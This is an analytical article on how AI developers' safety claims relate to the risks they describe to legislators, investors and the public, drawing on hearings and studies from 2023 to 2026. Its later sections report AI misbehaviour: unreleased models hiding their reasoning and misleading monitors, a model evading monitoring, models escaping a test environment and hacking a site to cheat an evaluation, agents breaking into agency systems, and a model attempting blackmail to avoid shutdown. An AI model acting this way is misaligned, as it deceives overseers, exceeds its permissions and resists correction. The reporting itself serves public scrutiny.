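# AI developers' safety claims, the risks they describe to policymakers, and the effect on regulation

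## What counts as a gap between a safety claim and a risk warning?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. When they offer these models to customers, they make safety claims, which are statements that a model, or the company's handling of some danger, is acceptably safe. Since 2023 developers have also told legislators that AI could help people build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, or could escape human control. A risk statement is any statement that AI could cause a given harm, whoever the audience is.

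When one company makes both safety claims and risk warnings, people become suspicious, though they disagree about which to doubt. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, described a debate that ranged from the end of humanity to accusations of hype ahead of a share sale. Jones thought governments had to act either way. But judging the companies' candour depends a good deal on whether their safety claims and risk warnings can both be true.

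### Where developers speak, and what binds them

What counts as a gap depends largely on the channel a developer uses. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. They also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. In addition, they advertise, testify, answer government consultations, lobby, file papers with securities regulators and argue in court. The duties below are given only in outline and are American unless marked otherwise.

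| Channel | Main audience | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Customers, researchers, regulators | California requires a published report with each new frontier model and bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Safety framework | The public, regulators, other developers | California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it; they may change it if they publish their reasons |
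| Marketing | Customers, the public | The Federal Trade Commission Act bars deceptive commercial practices |
| Testimony | Legislators | Knowingly false statements to a congressional inquiry are a crime; the House of Commons can treat deliberately misleading evidence as contempt |
| Consultation response | Officials | Knowingly false statements of material fact to a federal agency are a crime; opinions and forecasts are much harder to police |
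| Lobbying | Legislators, ministers and their staff | Lobbyists must report clients, issues and money, but not what they said |
| Securities filing | Investors | Companies must disclose material risks and answer for materially misleading statements, including half-truths |
| Court paper | Judges, opposing parties | Lawyers need a factual basis for what they assert; a false sworn declaration is perjury |

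A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list whatever might go badly, because investors can sue over a material risk that it left out. An advertiser has no such reason to dwell on danger. The law would therefore produce some difference in tone between a prospectus and a product page even if a company honestly described the same view of the risks in both.

Companies also combine safety claims with statements about regulation. In an earlier exchange with Computer Weekly, an OpenAI spokesperson argued that 92% of the Fortune 500 would not be using the company's tools if the models were not safe or capable, and added that OpenAI had been among the first in the industry to call for regulation. The customer figure is evidence of commercial confidence, but it is very weak evidence about rare, severe harms, which most corporate customers would never encounter.

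Voluntary documents may have more legal force than they appear to. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that the test in American negligence law is whether conduct was reasonable, and common practice does not settle that. Their example is a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at stake. By the same reasoning, a developer that matched its competitors' precautions could still have fallen short of its duty, and a court could use a voluntary standard to help decide what the developer should have done. This is an argument from analogy, so it does not establish how a court would treat a language model. The European Union's AI Act goes further, as Kierans and colleagues explain, by imposing statutory obligations on developers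 of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

### Framing

Two people can describe the same event truthfully and leave listeners with opposite ideas of what to do about it. Communication researchers call this framing. The standard definition, from Robert Entman's 1993 article *Framing*, is selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and how to remedy it. A text need not contain all four.

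OpenAI's account of a cancelled release includes a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. In October 2026 Tom Duff Gordon, the company's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs why it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem was that the model "didn't refuse enough", as LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quoted him. The cause was that it had not progressed enough with alignment, the training that makes a model act as its developers intend. He judged the company favourably, presenting the decision as evidence that OpenAI "takes safety really seriously". The remedy was the company's own decision to hold the model back.

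The MPs who heard him framed decisions of this kind differently. In their later report, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, they objected that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its own systems meet it. They attributed this to the lack of a legal framework, said the public is entitled to know who sets the limits, and proposed a regulator with power to delay or prohibit a release. On this view, OpenAI could lawfully have made the opposite decision about Astra. Both framings can be accurate, so even a large difference between them does not show that anyone has contradicted themselves.

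### Four gaps that need different evidence

Critics who say that a company's words do not add up may have any of four complaints in mind.

An audience gap exists when a company tells one audience something that it denies to another, or omits when the other audience needed to know it. A difference in emphasis is weak evidence of such a gap. Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, cited both "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" in its public reply to Coxon, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A good case for an audience gap would need a specific fact that the company told lawmakers but not investors or customers, or the reverse.

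An evidence gap is a gap between a mitigation (a measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe) and the proof that it works. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that this gap is unavoidable with present methods. Developers train a model on human preferences and then try to break it with hostile prompts, a practice called red teaming. They can test only a limited sample of prompts, so good results support a prediction about the model's future answers but can't guarantee them. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that public safety claims partly serve to manage unease about a technology that nobody can fully verify. Their standard is demanding, since a safeguard can fall well short of a guarantee and still prevent a lot of harm. They acknowledge some evidence that filters on a model's inputs and outputs make it harder to misuse.

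Outsiders often cannot inspect the evidence behind a developer's claims. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so that it could assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, but the published report had passages removed. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to the Commons committee, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to supply the missing text because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, in a reply with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would at least partly meet the commercial objection, so the company's answer to that request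 is more informative than its first refusal.

A conduct gap is a difference between what a company promises and what it then does. The date of the promise matters because companies can revise their promises. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The previous version had committed the company to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as taking back a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. Changing a promise in public is different from breaking it in secret, but it still gives people less reason to rely on the next one. It also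 makes later promises harder to interpret. Developers told MPs in October that they would not release unsafe models, and a listener would need to know whether "unsafe" referred to a model's total risk or only to its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what competitors' models already make possible.

The remaining kind of gap, a remedy gap, is between how grave a company's warning is and the rules it supports. The Business Times article *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes the company's draft bill for the US Congress, which would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. Whether proposals like this match the warnings is a question of policy. A remedy gap gives grounds for asking about a company's motives, but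 it is not a contradiction, because a company can sincerely believe that a danger is grave and that a particular law would handle it badly.

### A test for conflict

Two statements can conflict only if they are about the same thing. Four questions check for that:

- Do they concern the same model?
- Do they concern the same date?
- Do they concern the same harm?
- Do they both describe the risk before mitigation, or both the residual risk that remains after it?

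If any answer is no, both statements may be true. Even if every answer is yes, the statements count as a gap only if they contradict each other. "Safe" and "harm is possible" do not, because "safe" can mean that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Some safety claims are easy to test because they are specific. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a model Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe by acting on aims its developers did not intend. It judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". A warning about terrorists using a chatbot concerns a different harm, so it does not contradict that finding.

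One of the report's internal reviewers was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from AI systems that help to develop their successors. His warning is compatible with the report because the two concern different models and different dates.

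One could reasonably object that the test is too lenient on companies here. If current models help build future ones, the risk from a future model comes partly from using the current one. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated with substantial uncertainty that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A claim that a model is safe for customers can be true without covering this route to harm. The remedy is to apply the question about harm strictly and check whether the claim covers the model's use inside the company as well as its sale.

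### The Commons hearing of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said of the company's deployed models that "we think they are safe and we have mitigations in place". He said that the immediate risk was in cybersecurity, and that the company's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. He also said it was possible that "real harm could be caused" by helping people to create biological or chemical weapons. These quotations come from LBC's news report, which may have combined answers to different questions, so little weight should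 be given to how close together they appear.

The safety claim covers currently deployed models with mitigations in place. It doesn't specify a harm, so it presumably includes biological ones. The remark about biology can be read in several ways because it doesn't specify a model, a date, or whether mitigations are in place.

- He meant AI in general, including other companies' models. The two statements are then consistent, because the claim covers only Anthropic's.
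- He meant a future or unreleased Anthropic model. This is also consistent. Nearly seven weeks later an MP's written question, in Reed and Elmore (2026), *USA*, referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, and a claim about "deployed" models would not have covered it.
- He meant that deployed models could do harm without their safeguards. This is consistent provided the safeguards work, which turns the matter into an evidence gap.
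- He meant that a small risk remains with the safeguards on. This is consistent if "safe" means acceptably safe, though he gave no figure or threshold for what is acceptable.
- He meant that deployed models, with safeguards on, pose a risk of biological harm that Anthropic itself considers unacceptable. Only this reading contradicts the safety claim.

The third and fourth seem the most natural, since he mentioned mitigations and spoke of biology as a possibility. The quoted words don't require the fifth.

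To establish a contradiction, a critic would need evidence about those models at that time. The most direct evidence would be an internal assessment from before 13 October that put a deployed model's residual biological risk above the company's own limit. Test results could also count if they showed that Anthropic knew of a reliable way around its biological safeguards and had not fixed it. The company's published risk reports are the obvious place to start. In one of them, Anthropic treats a model's capabilities, the mitigations and the overall risk of novel chemical and biological weapons under separate headings, and elsewhere reviews the evidence on "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an edition from August 2026, which is close enough to the hearing for a fair comparison. Because "we think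 they are safe" is a statement of belief, evidence that came to light only afterwards could prove the claim wrong but could not show that Booth-Smith disbelieved it.

The company holds most of that evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it depends on developers to hand them over, and in September LBC relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The Cabinet Office answered that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the October hearing that it does not certify, approve or reject models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among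 ten gaps in the British system. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the institute or the intelligence agencies produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported. The usefulness of that offer depends on whether those bodies get enough access to find such evidence, and Anthropic currently decides how much access the institute gets.

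## What have AI developers told lawmakers about the risks?

AI executives had been describing the dangers of their technology to legislators for more than three years when OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before MPs in October 2026. The harms they named changed less than how much they emphasized them. At the main hearings, no company witness gave a probability of catastrophe, although several chief executives had done so elsewhere.

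### The Senate in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, two months after the company released its GPT-4 model. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) mostly described harms people could already see: false answers, disinformation, harmful content reaching children, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He wrote that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content OpenAI's rules forbade, and that the benefits of the company's deployed tools "vastly outweigh the risks". On future models, he said only that OpenAI was developing tests for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He suggested licensing the most powerful models but did not mention extinction.

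Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, then asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman, who was under oath, responded with optimism about jobs and asked senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had never told them his worst fear. Only then did Altman say he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong" (Hendrix, 2023).

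Altman's first answer is easy to excuse, because Blumenthal's question had steered him towards employment. His second is harder to excuse, because Marcus had pointed out what was missing and Altman still didn't say what the harm would be, how likely it was or when it might come. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That didn't contradict his testimony, since "significant harm to the world" is broad enough to include extinction. But his answer had left out the risk the senator was asking about, even though he was evidently willing to state it publicly.

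Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more specific when he testified to the same subcommittee in July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) groups the risks by how soon they might arise. He said that bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two to three years, AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, especially with biological weapons. In the longer term, a sufficiently powerful and autonomous system might threaten humanity as a whole.

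Amodei based the biological warning on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. The study examined whether AI models could supply the expertise for steps in making a biological weapon that can't be learned from textbooks or a search engine. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two or three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. The forecast was specific about the harm, the timing and the condition, but it was hard to check because he described the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators the rest in private.

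Amodei was vaguer about existential risk, which he called "at least potentially real". He gave no probability or date for it, and thought legislators would do best to approach it indirectly, by dealing with nearer dangers first. His spoken remarks concentrated on biology, where he saw an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also shows how a careful forecast could change when a politician repeated it. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements beforehand, said several witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers in two years, and that it might be sooner. If Blumenthal meant Amodei's forecast, he left out the upper end of its range and its condition about safeguards.

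Much of what executives told senators that year cannot be compared in this way because they said it in private. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Altman, Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all attended the first. Participants took no oath, and the Senate published no transcript. Many submitted written statements, but Altman's hearing suggests that prepared statements can leave out important remarks, since he came closest to naming his worst fear in an unscripted reply to another witness.

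### Toner's testimony and the race with China

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. In September 2024 she told the same Senate subcommittee that company insiders and policymakers had come to talk about different things (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). Her main example was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a human. She said people in policy circles often treated it as science fiction or "a marketing ploy", while inside the companies it was a serious goal. Many staff thought it achievable in 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. The same people, she said, believed that building it could be "incredibly dangerous". William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the same hearing that AGI could be built in three years, according to The Decoder's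 *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*.

In a footnote, Toner quoted two statements about the risk that were missing from the 2023 testimony. Amodei had put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and Altman had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". A sceptic could discount some of Toner's account because of the way she left OpenAI, but anyone could check those two quotations, and they support half of her claim. The other half, that policymakers didn't take the danger seriously, doesn't fit this subcommittee well, since Blumenthal had spoken of human extinction from the chair fourteen months earlier. A better description of the gap seems to be that senators had heard extinction was possible, but the executives had not told them how probable they thought it was.

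Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to beat China in AI. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential, and reported that Altman stressed the importance of not "slowing down" American AI with ill-considered regulation. He had also called American leadership critical in 2023, but now he made a new argument from it, that badly designed rules might lose the American lead. Amodei, by contrast, had argued in 2023 that a secure lead would give the country "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies.

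The change of emphasis would have led a senator who knew only the two hearings to conclude that the industry had become much less worried, but it doesn't show that Altman had changed his mind about the danger.

### The warnings of 2026

Altman's tone had changed again by the spring of 2026. After two attacks on his San Francisco home in one week, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September, the week OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). KEYT reported that nearly 1,400 AI company employees had signed a letter in July asking the US government to regulate AI and slow it down, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control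 them.

Both chief executives warned the UN Security Council about AI on 23 September. Amodei told diplomats that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that he named biological weapons and loss of control over advanced models as two routes to disaster. Altman warned that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions that people could no longer understand or control. He was also concerned about who would own the technology. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks of Unchecked* (2026) quoted him as saying that anyone who claimed to be its only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else".

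Amodei described the same two dangers to the council as he had to the Senate in 2023. He had told the Senate that the long-term risks were "abstract and distant", but he told the council that AI was "the most important global security issue facing the world today". In its defence, Anthropic told Wired that it has consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Amodei's public testimony supports that reasonably well, though Altman's testimony changed much more.

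### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about AI risk and possible legislation. Meta had confirmed in late September that it would attend. Council speaker Julie Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) that the other three agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after a subpoena, and the city was pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

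All four company witnesses testified under oath. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, listed them beforehand:

- Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities
- Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations
- Alice Friend, who leads Google's policy on AI and emerging technology
- Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation

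Only Graham ran technical testing. The other witnesses could state their companies' positions but were unlikely to know firsthand how a particular model had behaved in a test. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take* (2026) reported that the witnesses generally told councillors that their systems were already improving people's daily lives and that the companies were focusing on safety.

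Menin asked each of the four companies to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. "I don't know", Dwyer said. She added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was "remotely acceptable", and that developers should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that they could keep it under human control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage was unimportant and said the commitment to safety mattered, which she said OpenAI had made. Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk, and Ya Libnan quoted her calling the answers "troubling at best".

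Dwyer had a better case than Menin allowed. As Toner had told the Senate, there is no agreed scientific method for measuring this kind of risk, so any figure would have been a personal guess. Dwyer's condition for training a model was more useful to a legislator than a guess, because outsiders could in principle hold OpenAI to it. But the number does matter to a council choosing between, say, a disclosure rule and a ban. And if even 1% is unacceptable, councillors needed to hear why OpenAI thought its own work fell below that, which a commitment to safety doesn't explain.

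Menin also asked who would be legally liable if a model caused serious financial harm or a death. She appeared frustrated at the lack of direct answers, according to Ya Libnan. Friend supported a "comprehensive" federal framework and repeated Google's long-held principle that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That principle covers someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud. It is much less help when a model does damage that nobody asked for and the developer, the business using the model and the customer all blame one another.

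Three former employees of AI companies described the risks to the council very differently. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month before, thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, which could end in extinction, though he gave no odds for extinction itself. He said the companies had kept a start-up habit of breaking things and fixing them later, which suited a photo-sharing app but not AI. Asked about competition with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building an adversary of their own, in the form of AI that does not share human aims. He said it might one day be more powerful than China. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, asked the industry to be more open and to slow down.

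These forecasts are no more measurable than the ones the companies declined to give. But a council with subpoena power could use internal documents to investigate the former employees' testimony about company culture. According to KSAT, those employees described recklessness at firms whose representatives had just sworn that they focused on safety.

### What executives say elsewhere

The companies' leaders have given estimates more freely outside hearings. The quotations from Amodei and Altman in the table's last column come from Toner's footnote. The other estimates come from Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language summary of an Axios article published a month after the China hearing.

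| Company | Told officials | Said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existential risk is "at least potentially real" (Amodei, 2023) | 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation (Amodei) |
| OpenAI | "I don't know" (Dwyer, 2026) | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" (Altman) |
| Google | No figure (Friend, 2026) | The risk is fairly high (Sundar Pichai, chief executive) |
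| SpaceXAI | Sent no witness to New York | 20% (Musk) |

Holod presented all of these estimates as chances that AI would destroy humanity, but Amodei's words were broader and would also cover a disaster that most people survived. A witness who has seen a chief executive's estimate narrowed in this way has some reason to keep numbers out of a hearing. Still, the obvious solution is to give the number with its definition. Graham or Dwyer could have told the council what their own chief executives had said publicly and explained why the company did not adopt it as a finding.

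Other industry leaders have downplayed the extreme risks. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly dismissed fears of extinction. CBS News's report on the New York hearing quoted Meta describing "personal superintelligence" as something it wanted to make widely accessible, with safety "core to everything we do". Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had said the month before that he feared superintelligence. Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI developers depend on, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but he called the current fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that anyone can download. He told the Security Council that cyberattacks might increasingly come from proprietary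 systems and that defenders would rely on open ones. Amodei, whose company sells access to a proprietary system, had warned the Senate in 2023 that bad actors could repurpose open-source models.

So each of these leaders describes the danger in a way that suits his company's business. Lawmakers therefore have reason to hear from several of them. But the match is weak evidence of insincerity, because people also found or join companies whose business fits what they already believe.

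### What employees told Axios

In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed by models the companies had not released. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and in some tests the systems had been difficult or at times impossible to control. Some sources believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

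Dwyer had said under oath in New York that developers should not train models without an extremely strong case that they could control them. If some of the models that were hard to control in the tests belonged to OpenAI, it had trained at least one that didn't meet her standard. But IBTimes UK doesn't tie the tests to one company, and its sources were anonymous. Dwyer was also saying what developers ought to do, which is not quite the same as claiming that OpenAI had always done it. Councillors could have asked her about this directly had they known about the tests. They had some warning, since Axios had reported in September that the released version of Astra was better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring.

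The companies did not deny the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even at a cost. It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The employees' account and Coxon's are hard to reconcile. When he resigned, Coxon wrote that many executives express fear in private but soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios in November thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and would put profit first. Coxon's account implies that executives understate what they believe, while the employees'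 account suggests that they may believe what they say and be wrong. Both could be true of different people, but a legislator would respond differently to each. Sworn questioning might bring out concerns that executives play down in public, but it would do little to correct a sincere mistake about the risks.

### Why the message changed

New evidence explains the warnings of 2026 fairly well. When Amodei testified in 2023, he placed loss of control in the distant future. By the time he spoke at the UN, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, and agents had broken into the systems of several federal agencies, as Chen noted. New evidence explains 2025 less well, because the evidence of danger was growing at about the time when senators heard least about it from Altman. Within weeks of his testimony on China,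 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its four risk levels, with extra safeguards. In one of the company's experiments, the model had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Holod reported. The two to three years in Amodei's biological forecast had also nearly passed.

Politics better explains that hearing. The committee had chosen to focus on competition with China, and a witness mostly answers the questions he gets. But federal politics can't explain the change in 2026, because the White House was still hostile to regulation. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and told the General Assembly the day before the Security Council briefing that he would not stifle the technology. Amodei and Altman still gave their warnings at the UN, where other governments wanted international rules. By then they were also under pressure from their own staff.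 Coxon's resignation post drew more than 115 million views, and within days Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed that AI development should slow down.

Sceptics have a commercial explanation for these warnings, which Fortune (2026) summarised as a push to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Coxon's case is poor evidence for it. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up" its valuation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That supports his sincerity, but not that of executives who still run the companies. It is also unclear whether frightening stories raise share prices. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time on the morning of the November report, although IBTimes UK didn't establish that the report caused the fall.

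Commercial interest may have more influence on which dangers executives describe. A company loses little by warning about future models or other people's misuse, but may lose a lot by giving details of how its current models fail. Most of the testimony focuses on future models and other people's misuse. A sincere forecaster who expected the worst dangers to come later would have a similar focus, so the pattern doesn't show whether commercial interest shaped the testimony. Amodei's statement to the Senate in 2023 is harder for sceptics to explain. He said that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". A well-funded company might expect to cope with such tests better than its rivals, but this is still an odd thing to volunteer if the aim is to sell more AI.

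## What do the same companies tell the public and investors?

The companies' websites carry many of the warnings that executives have given lawmakers, including that terrorists could use AI to make bioweapons, so the public has had access to the alarming message as well as the reassuring one. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety on these sites. It found that the companies spread responsibility widely but leave it unclear who would be accountable for harm.

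### Seventy-five documents from three companies

De and colleagues picked the three companies because market-share data showed that their chatbots were widely used. They used Google to search each company's site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results from each. They left out marketing and anything by outside authors. Of the 75 documents, 38 were blog-style updates, 28 were opinion or perspective pieces, and nine gave guidance or reported research. They finished collecting documents in July 2025.

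Their method, critical discourse analysis, is a close reading of how language gives some people authority and makes particular arrangements seem normal. They labelled what each document discussed and how, then compared the labels across the whole set to look for patterns and omissions. Two authors developed the labels using samples, and De then applied them to all 75 documents.

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies accepted plenty of responsibility and also assigned some to others. Google placed developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", asked governments for guidance, and expected users not to trust AI more than it deserved. OpenAI and Anthropic also called on policymakers to act. But on accountability, De and colleagues found little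 about who would face consequences if these efforts failed. Google advised governments to leave liability law alone until thorough research had shown that existing law didn't work, which is close to the position its witness took in New York.

The companies also presented themselves as the right ones to manage the danger. OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of AGI on society. Google thought self-regulation, alone or shared with government, was the most effective practical approach "in the vast majority of instances", and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". But Google conceded that leaving some transformative uses to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues think this concession reinforced Google's authority over everything else. They may be right, but it is hard to see what Google could have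 written that would count against this interpretation, since saying nothing would have looked worse.

De and colleagues are also suspicious of companies' descriptions of safety as a process that never ends, arguing that such statements leave room for later failures. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Such statements do leave that room, but given the limits of testing that Spelda and Stritecky describe, an honest developer would have to write something similar.

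An interpretive study of this size can show that certain themes are present, but not how common they are across everything the companies publish, what the companies intended, or what readers took away. De and colleagues openly draw on feminist scholarship and critiques of Big Tech, and researchers with other commitments might have weighed the same passages differently. Many of the study's Google quotations, including those on liability and self-regulation, come from a single document. Accountability may be missing from the blog posts because companies usually settle who bears a loss in contracts and terms of service. De and colleagues also excluded marketing, so their sample misses the pages most likely to reassure customers.

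### Why a prospectus differs from a blog post

Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out a material risk, but no law makes the company discuss bioweapons on its blog. Investors have little to sue over if a listed danger never arrives, and those who lose money can't easily claim that the company hid a risk it had described in print. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every danger they can think of, whether or not it worries the executives.

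In September 2026 the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic's prospectus would be a new kind of test, because the company's officers and directors would have to sign their names to a description of existential risk, previously "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". This is only half right. Signing a prospectus makes a false statement legally risky, but including a warning still carries little legal risk, often less than leaving it out. A long list of frightening risks is therefore weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Details that a lawyer could not have copied from another company's filing are more informative.

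Warnings do carry one legal risk. They show that the company foresaw the harm, which could help someone who sues over the harm itself. A coalition of advocacy organisations is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

### AI warnings in annual reports

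Publicly traded companies must describe their main risks every year, in the United States on a form called the 10-K. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies, for words connected with AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. When the researchers checked a random sample of 385 keyword matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

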